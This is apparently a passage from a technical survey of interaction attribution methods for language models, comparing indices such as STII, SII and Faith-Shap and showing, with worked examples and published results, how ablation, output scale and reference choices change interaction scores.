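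### Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers

All the indices so far use only two states for a token, present and absent. Gradient-based methods also use the states in between, which are produced by moving the token's embedding gradually from the neutral replacement to the real word.

Integrated Gradients, the single-input method behind both interaction methods, follows a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the slope for each input on the way:

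IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫ ∂F/∂x_i dα, taken at x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

Integrated Hessians applies this twice, computing the Integrated Gradients of an Integrated Gradients score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give the pair score as

2(x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫∫ st × ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j ds dt,

with the second derivative taken at x′ + st(x − x′), and s and t both running from 0 to 1.

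The product x₁x₂x₃, with each input moving from 0 to 1, is a smooth version of the AND. The first application gives each input a third of the product, and the second splits each third into three parts of 1/9. The score for each pair is 2/9, with one part from each order of application, and the score for each single input is 1/9. The scores add up to 1, but part of the triple's effect is now in the single scores.

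This happens even when no effect is too large to score. For the product of two inputs, the pair gets only 1/2 and each input keeps 1/4, because the second application also moves the input whose attribution it is dividing. Another limitation is practical, since Integrated Hessians vanish in standard ReLU networks, according to Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. These networks consist of linear pieces, whose second derivatives are zero.

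Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's Sum of Powers avoids the leak by holding one input fixed. A single input's score is its Möbius coefficient. For a pair i and j, the method keeps i present, computes i's Integrated Gradients score in every context of the other inputs, and finds j's Shapley value for that score. It then repeats this with i and j exchanged and adds the two results. In the three-token AND, token i's score is 1/3 when both other tokens are present and zero otherwise. The other two tokens split that 1/3 equally, so each gets 1/6, and a pair's score is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, as under STII.

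The two methods give different scores when the inputs have different powers. For x₁²x₂x₃, Sum of Powers gives 3/8 to each pair that contains x₁ and 1/4 to the remaining pair. STII gives all three pairs 1/3, because it only uses input values of 0 and 1, which squaring doesn't change.

### The scores side by side

For the AND of three tokens, with scores for singles and pairs only, the results are:

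| Method | Each single token | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STII | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| SII | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Möbius, cut off at pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Efficiency requires the scores to sum to 1, and interaction distribution requires single tokens to score zero. By symmetry, each of the three pairs must then score 1/3. Any method that gives each pair 1/2 must either exceed the total or give negative scores to single tokens.

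### The dispute over axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that SII inflates joint effects. In their linear model with a cross term c, the three pair scores add up to 3c/2 instead of c. For an AND of n tokens the pair scores add up to n/2 instead of 1, so no fixed correction factor would work. They also try subtracting half of the pair scores from the Shapley values, which is the n-Shapley correction at order 2. It restores the sum but leaves each single input with 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6, even though each input adds 1 by itself. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

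SII can be defended as a measure of average joint effects rather than shares of the output. The effect of a triple is part of the joint effect of each of its three pairs, so adding up the pair scores counts it more than once. Measuring joint effects doesn't require adding up the scores, though. SII is therefore useful for finding how strongly two tokens affect each other on average, but not for finding how much of the output a pair accounts for.

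Their other objection concerns the majority function, for which SII's pair scores are all zero. With three inputs, SII gives the triple a score of −2. When Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the scores of all sets, the total grows in magnitude without limit as inputs are added, and its sign keeps changing. For three, four, five and six inputs, the formula gives totals of −1, 2, 7 and −8, although the function's output never exceeds 1.

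The −2 is weak support for this objection, because STII gives the same number. At k = 3, its scores for the majority of three are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. The triple is negative because the three pair scores add up to 3, while the output is only 1. Large numbers of alternating sign come from the function's Möbius coefficients, so they appear in any index that scores the full set by its coefficient. STII's advantage is that its other scores always cancel the excess.

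Tsai and colleagues call STII's lower-order scores "impoverished" because they are measured only in the context of the reference input. In the team of 11 where each pair subtracts 0.2 from the payoff and all STII scores are zero, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. For a team of five, the true payoff is 3, while Faith-Shap predicts 2.84 and STII predicts zero.

In a second example, a family of 11 runs wind turbines. One member alone brings in 3. From two members upward, m members bring in 2m − 2 ln(m + 1), so each new member adds more than the last. (The printed formula has the opposite sign on the logarithm, which doesn't reproduce the paper's scores.) Faith-Shap gives a pair +0.07 and Banzhaf +0.09. STII gives −0.29 and SII −0.12, because two members together bring in much less than twice what one brings in alone, and both indices give that comparison considerable weight.

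In STII's defense, its single scores at k = 2 can be interpreted on their own, as the change in output when that token is the only one kept. A Faith-Shap single score makes sense only together with the pair scores it compensates for. In the team example, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to someone who would achieve nothing alone, while STII correctly gives zero. In the AND, Faith-Shap gives −1/6 to tokens that never lower the output. STII's single scores at k = 2 can't be negative if the value function is monotone, meaning that it never falls when more tokens are kept.

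"Faithful" is not a neutral standard either, because how well the scores fit depends on how much weight each version of the text gets. For a text of 20 tokens, Faith-Shap gives the versions with one token about five times the total weight of the versions with ten, and the same is true of the versions with 19.

Much of the disagreement over pair scores comes down to the contexts in which each index measures them. For a pair in a text of 20 tokens, the weights are:

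| Other tokens present | STII | SII | Faith-Shap, k = 2 | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | under 0.001% |
| 9 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 18.5% |
| 18 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% | under 0.001% |

No axiom can determine which column is right, because that depends on what the analyst wants to know. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach a similar view. In their general framework, each method is a policy for distributing joint effects, and the choice of policy depends on the goal. The table also shows that none of the four indices mainly measures what a pair does in the text as written. SII gives this the most weight, as the last row shows, but that weight is only one part in 19.

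### A pair score as two directed effects

Interaction scores are usually symmetric: "not" and "bad" share one number. Baniecki and colleagues ask instead how much one token influences the attribution of another, and call the answer a meta-attribution. To find the influence of j on i:

1. Keep token i present throughout.
2. For each set of other tokens, compute i's attribution in the text that contains only i and that set.
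3. Treat this attribution as a new value function of the other tokens, and compute the Shapley value of j.

When the attribution is the Shapley value, the two directed effects of a pair add up to its STII score at k = 2. In "not bad", the Shapley value of "not" is −0.1 alone and 0.4 when "bad" is present, so "bad" has an influence of 0.5 on "not". The Shapley value of "bad" rises from −0.6 to −0.1 when "not" is present, so "not" also has an influence of 0.5 on "bad". The two influences add up to 1.0, the pair's STII score.

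The proof starts from the Shapley value of i, which contains a share a(T)/t of the coefficient of every set T that includes i, where t is the number of tokens in T. The second Shapley value divides that share equally among the t − 1 other members of T, so the influence of j on i contains a(T) / [t(t − 1)]. The influence of i on j contains the same amount. The two add up to 2a(T) / [t(t − 1)] = a(T)/C(t, 2), which is STII's share for a pair.

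The two directions are therefore always equal for Shapley values, and each is half of the STII score. The result also shows how to divide a Shapley value into parts. In "not bad at all", the Shapley value of "not" is 0.53, which is the sum, apart from rounding, of −0.1 from the word alone, 0.57 from the influence of "bad" and 0.07 from the influence of "at all". Baniecki and colleagues prove that n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap also divide the Shapley value this way, with half of each pair score going to each member, but both indices start from a different score for the single token than STII does.

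One input's influence on another can differ from the reverse influence when the underlying attribution uses gradients or attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. For the product x₁x₂², with both inputs moving from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to the first input and 2/3 to the second. Each attribution falls to 0 when the other input is absent, so the second input's influence on the first is 1/3, and the first input's influence on the second is 2/3. Their sum is the Sum of Powers score of 1, which STII also gives, but a symmetric score can't show that the two influences differ.

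## Applying an index to text: what is removed and what is scored

Every index described so far requires a value function v. To apply an index to a text, the analyst has to define v by choosing which units to remove, how to remove them, which output to score and what counts as an empty text. Each choice can change an interaction score, and some can reverse its sign.

### The unit

A single token is often a poor unit to remove from a language model's input. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains how language models classify rows of a table, gives the example of a prompt that contains "Age: 50". Removing only the "5" leaves "Age: 0", an invalid value that may change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the importance of age. The method therefore treats each field's name and value as one unit and deletes them together.

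Splitting a word changes STII's scores, just as it changed the Shapley value in the AND of three tokens. If the first two of those tokens are pieces of one word, then at k = 2 the pair inside that word gets 1/3 of the effect, and the two pairs that cross its boundary get 2/3 in total. If whole words are the units, there is only one pair, and it gets the full effect of 1. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, dropped every English sentence with a split word because scores for word pieces are hard to match to grammatical relations between words.

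Removing larger units, such as whole sentences, makes long texts manageable. If each sentence is either kept or removed, a ten-sentence text has only 1,024 versions, however many words it contains. However, the scores then don't measure interactions within a sentence.

### Ways to ablate a token

Deleting a word moves later words to earlier positions, while replacing it keeps the positions but puts something else in its place. Dhamdhere and colleagues set the word's embedding to zero in their sentiment model. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) used padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, in the older models GPT-2 and BERT.

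Another option is to draw replacement words at random and average the model's output over many draws. Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish two versions. One draws the replacements independently of the remaining words, and the other draws words that could plausibly occur alongside them. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions give the same result only when the inputs are statistically independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

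The choice of replacement method can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose the text is "She flew to Los Angeles" and the output is 1 if the model recognises the city and 0 otherwise. With independent replacements, the model recognises the city only when both words of its name are kept, so their joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which indicates synergy. With plausible replacements, keeping either word can restore the other. If this always happens, either word is enough and the joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which indicates redundancy.

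Plausible replacements keep the text closer to normal language. Jumelet and Zuidema draw on work on causality to argue for independent replacements, because removing a word should break its connection to the remaining words. That argument seems stronger for someone who wants to know how the model combines two words, because the −1 above comes from the replacement procedure and not from the model. Plausible replacements suit the question of how much information each word adds to the rest of the text.

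### The output scale

The choice of output can create an interaction by itself. Suppose two tokens each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, and the log-odds start at 0. The same four versions of the text look like this on three scales:

| Tokens kept | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| first | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| second | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
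| both | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| Joint effect of the pair | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

The tokens are additive in log-odds but seem redundant in probability. Whichever token is added first raises the probability by 0.38, and the other raises it by only 0.10 because the probability is already close to its maximum of 1.

The sign of the joint effect depends on the starting point. If the log-odds start at −4, the probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.500, and the joint effect is +0.28. If they start at −2, it is exactly zero. For a yes-or-no decision, the sign also depends on the threshold. Starting from log-odds of 0, the pair scores +1 with a threshold of 3 and −1 with a threshold of 1.

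Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar conflicts for the Shapley values of single inputs. They studied logit and probit models, two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, with two independent inputs whose effects add up to a score, which is then converted to a probability. They remove an input by averaging over its possible values. When both inputs are at their means and the intercept is positive, both Shapley values are zero for the score but positive for the probability, because fixing an input at its mean reduces the uncertainty about the score, which raises the expected probability. With an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their probit formulas give Shapley values of 0.14 and 0.05, and imply an interaction of 0.07 even though the inputs don't interact in the score.

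Log-odds are better for studying how a model combines evidence, while probability shows what a user would notice. But a language model chooses among thousands of next tokens, computing a raw score, called a logit, for each and converting all the logits into probabilities together. The log-odds of one token are its logit minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, so they can show an interaction even when every logit is additive. Scoring the difference between two logits avoids this, but explains only why one token is more probable than another. Scoring a single logit also avoids it, but that logit can rise while the token's probability falls, if the other logits rise more.

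### Whole vectors and long answers

Some analysts score the whole output instead of one chosen token. Singhvi and colleagues compute the joint effect for every entry of the model's output vector and take the length of the result. A length is never negative, so this measure can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. With two possible answers, the joint effect of −0.28 above becomes the vector (−0.28, 0.28), whose length is 0.40. A joint effect of +0.28 becomes (0.28, −0.28), which has the same length. Lengths also don't add up to the total change, so the scores no longer satisfy efficiency.

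*TabSHAP* scores how close the predicted class distribution is to the one for the full input, with 1 meaning nearly identical. This score also loses the direction of a field's effect. A field that raised the probability of the predicted class and one that lowered it can both get positive scores, since removing either moves the distribution away from the original.

For an answer of many tokens, the analyst can fix the answer and score its log-probability, which is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it. STII is linear, so a pair's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens, and effects of opposite sign cancel. Earlier answer tokens also supply some of the information that the prompt would otherwise provide. For example, once the answer contains "Los", the model may need little of the prompt to predict "Angeles".

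Baniecki and colleagues average over up to 100 output tokens when they explain answers from the language model Gemma 3. Averaging prevents longer answers from getting larger scores, but it shrinks effects on only a few tokens. A joint effect of 2.0 on one token in a 100-token answer becomes 0.02.

### The reference input

The total that the scores divide depends on the reference input, which need not be blank. Suppose the reference for "not bad" is "so good", and the model scores "so good" at 0.7, "not good" at −0.5, "so bad" at −0.8 and "not bad" at 0.3. The joint effect of "not" and "bad" is then 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3, compared with 1.0 in the original example. This reference has the advantage that all four versions are ordinary English. But the scores now explain why "not bad" gets 0.4 less than "so good", and the explanation would be different with a different reference pair.

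Jumelet and Zuidema measured how much the choice of reference matters for STII. They trained a small network to recognise correctly nested brackets of two types, then checked whether the strongest interactions joined each bracket to its partner. A score of 1 means they always did, and random interactions score about 0.5. STII scored 0.583 with zero embeddings as the reference, and 0.999 with a reference that swapped every bracket for the other type, which kept the nesting intact.

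The result for zero embeddings did not hold for English. The researchers tested whether words in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, interacted most strongly with their grammatical parents. Zero embeddings gave the highest STII score, 0.741, followed by padding tokens at 0.708, replacement words drawn one at a time at 0.704, and replacement words drawn jointly at 0.658. The model's true interactions are unknown in this test, so a higher score means closer agreement with grammar but not necessarily a more accurate explanation.

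### Why ablated text is a problem for STII

A model learns mostly from complete sentences. A text with one real word and 19 padding tokens is unlike almost anything in its training data, so its output on that text may be weak evidence of how it handles normal text.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a systematic form of this problem. In one of their examples, an image model correctly detects a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out. They measure this missingness bias as the shift in how often the model predicts each class between intact and ablated inputs, and report that it tends to grow with the share of the input that is missing.

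STII is especially vulnerable to problems caused by ablation because its scores for sets smaller than k use only the most heavily ablated texts. In a 20-token text with k = 2, each single-token score compares the text with 19 tokens ablated to the text with all 20 ablated.

The closed form shows how far one bad value can spread. Suppose the model's output for the reference input is too high by 0.1, while every other value is right. For 20 tokens at k = 2:

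- Each single-token score is too low by 0.1, or 2.0 in total.
- Each pair score is too high by 0.01, or 1.9 in total across 190 pairs.

The two errors nearly cancel, leaving the sum off by only 0.1, so checking that the scores add up won't reveal the problem. A Shapley value would be too low by only 0.005, because it gives the reference input a weight of 1/20.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use more realistic replacements, either by averaging over plausible words or by having a second model fill the gaps. This requires more model runs and, as Sridhar and colleagues note, can introduce its own artifacts. The "Los Angeles" example shows one of them. Another remedy is to retrain the model on ablated inputs or change its architecture. Both require access to the model, and retraining takes a lot of compute. The scores then describe the altered model, which may combine words differently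 from the original.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal that needs less compute. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear transformation plus a constant to its logits. They fit this correction so that predictions on ablated inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones. For m classes it has only m² + m parameters, and any local optimum of the fitting problem is a global one. Fitting it requires access to the logits and a set of example inputs. For language, they tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". Separate corrections for different ablation rates worked better than a single one.

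Those separate corrections could distort interaction scores, a risk Sridhar and colleagues did not test. A single correction for all texts keeps additive logits additive. But if one correction adds 0.3 to the log-odds of texts containing only one of two tokens, and the corrections for the other texts add nothing, two tokens with additive effects get a joint effect of −0.6.

An analyst can also limit the damage by ablating fewer tokens. If only five words of a review can be removed, even the reference input is a mostly complete text. The other words get no scores, however, and the results apply only when those words are present.

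### Changing the ablation and repeating the test

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much the choice of ablation matters in practice. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, most of them released before 2025, and four English tasks with 500 examples each. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention and ablated the rest. They measured how much of the model's original prediction remained, relative to an empty text, and compared this with the results for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat.

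Each experiment had two runs. One deleted the tokens that were not chosen, and the other replaced them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that gave away the answer. In the illustration, the chosen tokens from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" are "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion preserves 79% of the prediction and gives a win rate of 92%. Replacement preserves 39% and gives a win rate of 68%.

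In five of 28 combinations of model and task, changing the ablation moved the win rate across 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%.

The direction of the gap varied with text length. These are the win rates for sentiment in short excerpts and in long film reviews, in per cent:

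| Model | Short, deletion | Short, replacement | Long, deletion | Long, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

On short texts, deletion gave the higher rate for six of the seven models. On long texts, replacement gave the higher rate for four. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, whereas replacement preserves its length. This explanation fits the two Llama models well, but GPT-2 and DeepSeek changed in the opposite direction.

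In a smaller test with GPT-2 on 100 short texts, the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion, but only 13.4% with padding tokens and 12.9% with unknown-word tokens, so the chosen tokens lost to most random sets under either kind of masking. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs, which is a reason for caution about interaction scores that use padding in GPT-2.

The study tested rankings of single tokens by attention and gradients, so it doesn't show how much STII scores would change. It does cover the kind of text STII depends on. With 20 tokens at k = 2, all of the weight for single-token scores and 28% of the weight for pair scores fall on versions that keep at most 20% of the text. However, Baniecki and colleagues found that their interaction results for a model that matches images with text were robust to different masking strategies.

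## Tests against interactions known in advance

Interaction scores depend on many of the analyst's choices, so a list of plausible word pairs is weak evidence that the scores are correct. A proper check compares the scores with an answer obtained independently. To get such answers, researchers have written functions with known interactions, trained networks on rules they chose, and asked people to mark word pairs. They have also used the scores to predict a model's outputs on ablated inputs.

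### Functions with planted interactions

The most direct check is to write a function with known interacting pairs of inputs and see whether an index ranks those pairs first. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, did this with four functions of 40 inputs. They were testing their own method, Archipelago, and included STII for comparison. Archipelago's first part, ArchDetect, looks for interacting pairs by measuring each pair's joint effect in only two contexts, the full input and the reference input. Its second part, ArchAttribute, then scores a set S by the total effect of keeping only that set, v(S) − v(∅).

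The results are AUC values, the chance that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one. Random ranking gives 0.5.

| Planted interactions | STII | SII | ArchDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of two inputs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two ANDs of 20 inputs each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| The same, but one AND needs its inputs absent | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| One AND of 20, and one that needs two inputs present and a third absent | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.0 |

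Tsang and colleagues explain that the other methods were not designed to detect interactions in the contexts that ArchDetect uses. The definition of STII suggests a different cause. Each AND of 20 inputs raises the output from −1 to 1, and STII divides this effect of 2 equally among the 190 pairs of those inputs, so each pair gets about 0.01. Pairs outside the ANDs get exactly zero. Exact STII scores, ranked by size, would therefore reach an AUC of 1.0 on all four functions.

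Exact scores for 40 inputs would take about a trillion evaluations, so the published figures must come from estimates. In any one random order, the whole effect of an AND goes to the pair of its inputs that arrive last, and the other 189 pairs get nothing. Scores from a single order would give the published average AUCs of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.51 on the last three functions. This match doesn't show how many orders the researchers sampled, but it suggests that STII failed here because large ANDs take many evaluations to estimate, rather than because the index ranks the wrong pairs.

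The test functions also suit ArchDetect. Suppose an output changes only when three particular inputs are present and three others are absent. None of the 15 pairs among these six inputs has a joint effect in the full input or at the reference input, so ArchDetect would miss them all. Exact STII gives every pair a nonzero score. Tsang and colleagues assume that such interactions don't occur, arguing that real words are unlikely to interact with meaningless placeholders.

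The interactions in a planted function are known with certainty, so these functions are good for finding errors in a method. But they contain only the interactions that their designer thought of, and a trained language model may contain others.

### Networks trained on known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema moved closer to real models in 2023 by training small networks on artificial languages. Each network had to distinguish valid strings from strings with one error. The researchers trained it until it made no mistakes on training or test strings, and argue that it must then rely on the rule, since no shortcut solves the whole task. They used three languages:

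- Identity rule: the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random, so only the first two should interact.
- Brackets: in the nested strings described earlier, each bracket should interact with its partner.
- Palindromes: the second half mirrors the first in a separate alphabet, and each symbol should interact with its mirror image.

Strings had at most 20 symbols, and the networks had one layer with 20 hidden units. The published results are for LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Transformers, the networks used in current language models, gave similar results. For each symbol, the researchers ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded the position of the correct partner. A perfect score is again 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

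These are the scores for STII with different ways of replacing symbols:

| Replacement | Identity rule | Brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 0.83 | 0.583 | 0.472 |
| Fixed swap for another valid string | – | 0.999 | 0.921 |
| Valid strings, scores averaged | 1.00 | 0.876 | 0.999 |
| Invalid strings, scores averaged | 1.00 | 0.820 | 0.917 |
| Symbols drawn one at a time | – | 0.881 | 0.760 |
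| Symbols drawn one at a time, by position | – | 0.906 | 0.792 |
| Missing symbols drawn jointly | – | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| Missing symbols drawn to fit those kept | – | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The definitions explain why zero embeddings do so badly on brackets. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a valid string and 0 for anything else, including any string with a zeroed bracket. Then v is an AND of all the brackets, and STII gives every pair the same score. No index that treats tokens symmetrically could identify the matching brackets, because v contains no information about which ones match.

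Swapping each removed bracket for the other type supplies that information. If both brackets in a pair change type, the string stays valid, so their joint effect in the full string is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Changing two brackets from different pairs breaks the string, so their joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The swap works because the researchers already know the rule, and Jumelet and Zuidema note that it is unclear how to apply the swap to natural language.

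STII had no clear advantage over simpler methods. With swapped brackets, SII scored 1.000, as did group ablation, which removes two tokens together and records the change in output. Integrated Hessians scored 0.837 and Archipelago 0.528. On the identity rule, Archipelago scored 1.00 with invalid strings as references but only 0.24 with valid ones. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that needs no reference input, scored 0.93 on the identity rule and 0.413 on brackets.

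This is stronger evidence than a test on a planted function, because the network learned its own way of solving the task. Its perfect accuracy shows which rule it follows on these strings, but not how it applies the rule. The scoring is also lenient, because it compares a correct pair only with other pairs that share one of its symbols. On the identity rule, an index could assign strong interactions between the random symbols and still score 1.

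### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether English words in RoBERTa interact most strongly with their grammatical parents, which they identified with a parser. They used a version of the model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable, and kept only sentences of at most 14 words so that they could compute SII and STII exactly.

| Replacement | STII | SII | Group ablation | Integrated Hessians |
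|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.702 | 0.577 |
| Padding | 0.708 | 0.668 | 0.757 | 0.516 |
| Words drawn one at a time | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.518 | – |
| Words drawn jointly | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.491 | – |

Most of these scores are well above chance, but they don't follow the pattern from the artificial languages. STII with joint draws scored 0.952 on brackets and 1.000 on palindromes, but here joint draws give STII its lowest score. Group ablation has the best score in the table, although it doesn't isolate interactions. In a model that simply adds up the effects of its words, group ablation gives each pair the sum of its two separate effects.

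Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that success on artificial languages may not predict success on English, or that RoBERTa may use grammatical relations less than they expected. This test can't separate these explanations, since nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa relies on. Parent rankings also got worse in longer sentences (correlation −0.38 for group ablation with padding), and agreement with grammar was only weakly related to the model's acceptability prediction (correlation 0.14). Jumelet and Zuidema call the step from small controlled tests to large models the "Attribution Generalisation problem" and consider it unsolved.

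### Human ratings and labelled pairs

Human judgements are available for natural text, but they describe what the text means to a reader. A model can reach the same conclusion in a different way, and then an accurate explanation of the model would not match those judgements.

The labels must also measure the same quantity as the scores. Tsang and colleagues compared attributions for BERT, a language model from 2018, with people's sentiment ratings of phrases. For single words, they compared the attributions with the weights of a simple linear model trained on the same dataset. They kept only each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores and computed correlations:

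| Method | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| STII | 0.754 | 0.286 |
| SII | 0.168 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 |

For STII, SII and Integrated Hessians, the phrase column covers only pairs. Tsang and colleagues explain the low figure for STII with a review that calls a film bad, terrible, awful and horrible. "Bad" and "awful" are negative together, yet STII gives the pair a positive score because their meanings overlap. Tsang and colleagues conclude that joint effects are hard to interpret as attributions.

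That is a fair warning to readers, but it doesn't show that STII measures joint effects wrongly. People rated the total sentiment of each phrase, which ArchAttribute measures by definition and a pair score does not. A closer comparison would add the two single-word scores to the pair score. For "awful" and "dreadful", the earlier example of overlap, this gives −0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.7, which is negative, as a reader would expect.

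At k = 2, STII and ArchAttribute both define a single token's score as v({i}) − v(∅). The gap for single words, 0.754 versus 0.809, must therefore come from the implementation, such as a different k or the handling of words that BERT splits into pieces.

In 2026, Baniecki and colleagues tested interactions in Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, against word pairs that people had marked as belonging together. Each of their 21 prompts contains two to four such pairs. Examples include "honey butter" in a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest, "false positive" in a report of a biopsy, and "not bad" in a description of a trip. They ran eight versions of Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and measured recall, the share of marked pairs that appear among a method's top-ranked pairs. They varied the cut-off for top-ranked pairs from 0 to 15% of all pairs.

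The test compared AttnLRP, which traces an output back through the network to single tokens, with the meta-attribution built on it. It did not include STII. The researchers found no significant differences between model sizes. They did find a difference between models with and without training to follow instructions, which they attribute to the models without this training misunderstanding some prompts.

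The scoring favours the interaction method in two ways. First, AttnLRP's score for a pair is the absolute value of the sum of its two attributions, so a pair with attributions of +2 and −2 scores zero. Baniecki and colleagues chose this rule to expose cases that single-token scores miss. Second, the interaction method gives each pair two directed scores, and the larger one counts. If the researchers rank it among all the directed scores, as their description suggests, random independent scores would place 28% of marked pairs in the top 15%, compared with 15% for AttnLRP.

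Baniecki and colleagues describe the analysis as a "systematic qualitative showcase of a few prompts". They say a rigorous comparison would also have to measure faithfulness to the model, for example by inserting and deleting pairs of tokens.

The correct answer is more certain in their test on models that match images with text. They arranged four labelled images in a grid and measured what share of the total interaction was between each object's name and its image. A random method scores 0.25. When they tested CLIP, one of these models, with four object names, a meta-attribution based on attention scored 0.90 and an earlier method based on Banzhaf interactions scored 0.79. This comparison did not include STII either.

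### Word pairs in film reviews

Tsai and colleagues compared Faith-Shap with other indices on a BERT model that predicts whether a film review is positive. The model used only the first two sentences of each review and was right on 82% of test reviews. Tsai and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 versions of each review with words deleted, and scored single words and pairs.

In a review that ends "I was completely blown away", the pair "blown away" had the highest score, 0.283. The researchers interpret this as a phrase whose words are meaningful only together. "Never forgot" scored 0.818, although each word had a negative score by itself, and "only good" scored −0.375, although each word had a positive one. Nobody knew in advance which pairs BERT used, so these results show only that the scores are plausible to a reader.

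Tsai and colleagues report that STII and SII gave interactions similar to Faith-Shap's but no meaningful scores for single words. They call STII's single-word scores trivial because those scores come from one-word reviews.

The definitions show how this can fill the top of an STII ranking with pairs, some without any evident meaning. Take an invented model and a review of 15 words. The model outputs 1 if "superb" and at least one other word are present, and 0 otherwise. At k = 2, the scores are:

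| Set | STII | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0.76 |
| each other single word | 0 | 0.02 |
| superb with any other word | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| any pair without superb | −0.01 | −0.004 |

STII puts 14 pairs at the top, and "superb, the" ranks as high as "superb, film". Faith-Shap ranks the single word "superb" far ahead of everything else. They differ because the model outputs zero for "superb" alone, so STII gives the word a score of zero and assigns the whole effect to pairs. If the model output 1 for "superb" alone, both indices would give the word a score of 1 and everything else zero. A real ranking therefore depends on how the model handles one-word texts, which are the texts least like its training data.

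Tsai and colleagues also checked sampled estimates against exact scores for 50 reviews of 15 words, short enough to run the model on all 32,768 versions of each review. Faith-Shap needed about 890 model runs to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, while STII needed 2,780 and SII 3,960. A squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.03, which is small enough to identify a pair like "blown away" but too large to rank pairs that score 0.01. The comparison doesn't show which index describes BERT better.

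### Predicting outputs on ablated texts

The last kind of test needs no human labels. An analyst adds up the scores of all the scored sets in an ablated text and compares the sum with the model's output for that text.

In the "superb" example, the model outputs 1 for "superb" with seven other words, where Faith-Shap predicts 0.97 and STII predicts 0.73. For "superb" alone the model outputs 0, which STII predicts exactly, while Faith-Shap predicts 0.76. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how much of the text the test removes. Most random subsets of a 15-word text contain about half its words, so a test on random subsets would favour Faith-Shap.

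Tsai and colleagues applied this test to their team and wind-turbine games, where Faith-Shap came much closer than STII for most group sizes. This is partly because Faith-Shap is defined to minimise a weighted version of this error.

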